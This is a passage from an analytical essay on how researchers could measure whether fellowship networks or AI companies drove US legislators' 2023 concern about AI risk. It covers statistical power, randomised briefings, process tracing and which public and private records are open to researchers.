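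Chance differences between offices also make the estimate uncertain. If the change in individual offices typically varies by about 15 points around the group average, the standard error of the difference between two groups of six is 15 × √(1/6 + 1/6), or about 8.7 points. The 95 per cent confidence interval around an estimated difference of 8 points then runs from roughly −11 to +27. A researcher would need about 55 offices in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of 8 points. That is about 110 offices in total, and the Senate has only 100.

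The comparison could also underestimate the fellows' influence. If their memos circulated among offices, or if they helped to organise events that every senator attended, they would have caused some of the 22-point rise in the other offices. Even if the 8-point estimate were exactly right, it would not explain that rise, which the companies, the rest of the network or the news could have caused. The result would therefore support the weak version of the rival explanation but would not settle whether the strong version is true.

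### Random assignment

A researcher can avoid selection bias by choosing at random which legislators receive a message. Adam Zelizer did this in a Southern state legislature, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. Working for a caucus of legislators, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators briefings on four bills chosen at random. He could then compare legislators' positions on the bills he had briefed them about with their positions on the other bills.

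The Niskanen Center presents the experiment as an optimistic account of lawmakers. In a later paper, *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. Legislators may trust someone who works for their own colleagues more than they trust a lobbyist, which could explain the contrast. If so, a fellow inside a senator's office would be more persuasive than a campaign group's lobbyist. But the bills in these experiments were ordinary state business, and legislators may be easier to persuade about a danger they have never considered.

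Groups could randomise their future work, although it is too late to do so for 2023. Horizon could choose at random between offices that are equally suitable for a fellow. ControlAI could randomly split legislators into two groups, brief one first, and let an independent researcher question both before it briefs the second. Schiff and Schiff have shown that an experiment with thousands of legislative offices is possible, though a new one would also need to measure beliefs.

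### A feasible study of 2023

A study of 2023 would have to combine records with interviews. It could start with the date each fellow began work and a dated collection of what the legislator had said about AI before and after that. *What Washington says about AGI* describes a way to build such a collection for about $300, using one AI model to search for every member's statements and another to score them. Its author calls the scores noisy, and the search found no substantial quotations for 151 members. For a study of influence, human readers should check the scores without knowing which offices had fellows.

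The most valuable records would be offices' requests for fellows. Horizon lets fellows and hosts choose each other, so some offices must have wanted a fellow and not got one. Those offices are a much better comparison for the offices that got fellows than the rest of Congress is, because they were interested too. The wording and date of a request would also show whether the legislator was already worried about AI when the office made it.

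Calendars would show who met the legislator and when, and drafts would show who first wrote a warning that later appeared in a speech or an order. Interviewers should speak to aides separately and, before showing them any documents, ask what worried their boss. They should also ask company lobbyists and advocates about each other. Dür describes a similar method, in which researchers compare a group's view of its own influence with other participants' views and then check both against what happened in the process. The table sets out in advance which explanation each finding would favour.

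| Evidence | Favours the network | Favours the developers | Favours events or prior concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows' start dates | Concern rises soon after a fellow arrives, but not in offices that asked for one and got none | Concern rises after executives' briefings, with or without a fellow | Concern rises everywhere at once, or before the fellow arrives |
| Requests for fellows | The office wanted help with another subject and became worried later | The request followed a company briefing and cited it | The request already described severe risks |
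| Calendars | Meetings with the network come before the first private sign of worry | Meetings with company heads come first | Worry comes before meetings with either |
| Drafts | A warning appears first in a fellow's or think tank's memo | It appears first in a company's briefing paper | Permanent staff or the official wrote it first |
| Interviews | Aides who were asked separately name the same adviser or memo | They name the same executive | They name ChatGPT, voters or the news |

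No single row would be enough evidence on its own. A memo may come before a speech without the senator having read it, and aides' accounts may agree because they have discussed the matter since. If several rows supported the same explanation in several offices, the case for it would be strong. Mixed results would also be useful. For example, if concern rose only in offices that had both a fellow and a visit from an executive, each side's influence probably depended on the other's.

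To test the strong version of the claim, the study would need to include offices that executives briefed but fellows never joined. It would also need to include White House and British officials, who are too few for statistical analysis, so process tracing is the only realistic method for them.

### Which records are public

Researchers can already read hearing transcripts, most comments to federal agencies and members' public statements. Other records are harder to get.

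| Record | Access |
|---|---|
| Fellows in Senate offices | Supervising senators must report who pays a fellow and how much |
| Fellows in House offices | No similar reporting rule; Horizon publishes biographies |
| Requests for fellows | Private; Horizon and the offices hold them |
| Legislators' calendars and memos | Mostly private, because the Freedom of Information Act does not cover Congress |
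| White House visitors | The Biden administration published most of its visitor logs |
| Drafts of Biden's order | Closed to public requests until January 2030, with limits on some records for up to 12 years after he left office |
| Federal agencies' emails | Open to requests, but agencies may withhold internal deliberations |
| British ministers' meetings | Published quarterly |
| British officials' memos | Open to requests, with exemptions for policy advice |

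Even the Senate's reports may have gaps. POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* found that Congress did not properly enforce its rules and that some fellows worked on issues directly related to the groups paying them. A researcher should check the reports against Horizon's biographies and fellows' accounts of their careers.

Researchers might be able to obtain the private records. Horizon could give a researcher its list of interested offices on condition that no office is named, and RAND could publish the drafts it sent to the White House. Both have said they did nothing improper, so they have some reason to cooperate. Companies could release the briefing papers their executives used in 2023, although they would probably want to remove commercial details.

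Interviews are the most urgent part. The drafts of Biden's order will still exist in 2030, but by then aides will be recalling events from seven years earlier. The public argument about who was responsible may also have influenced their accounts, and some will be working for the developers or the network.
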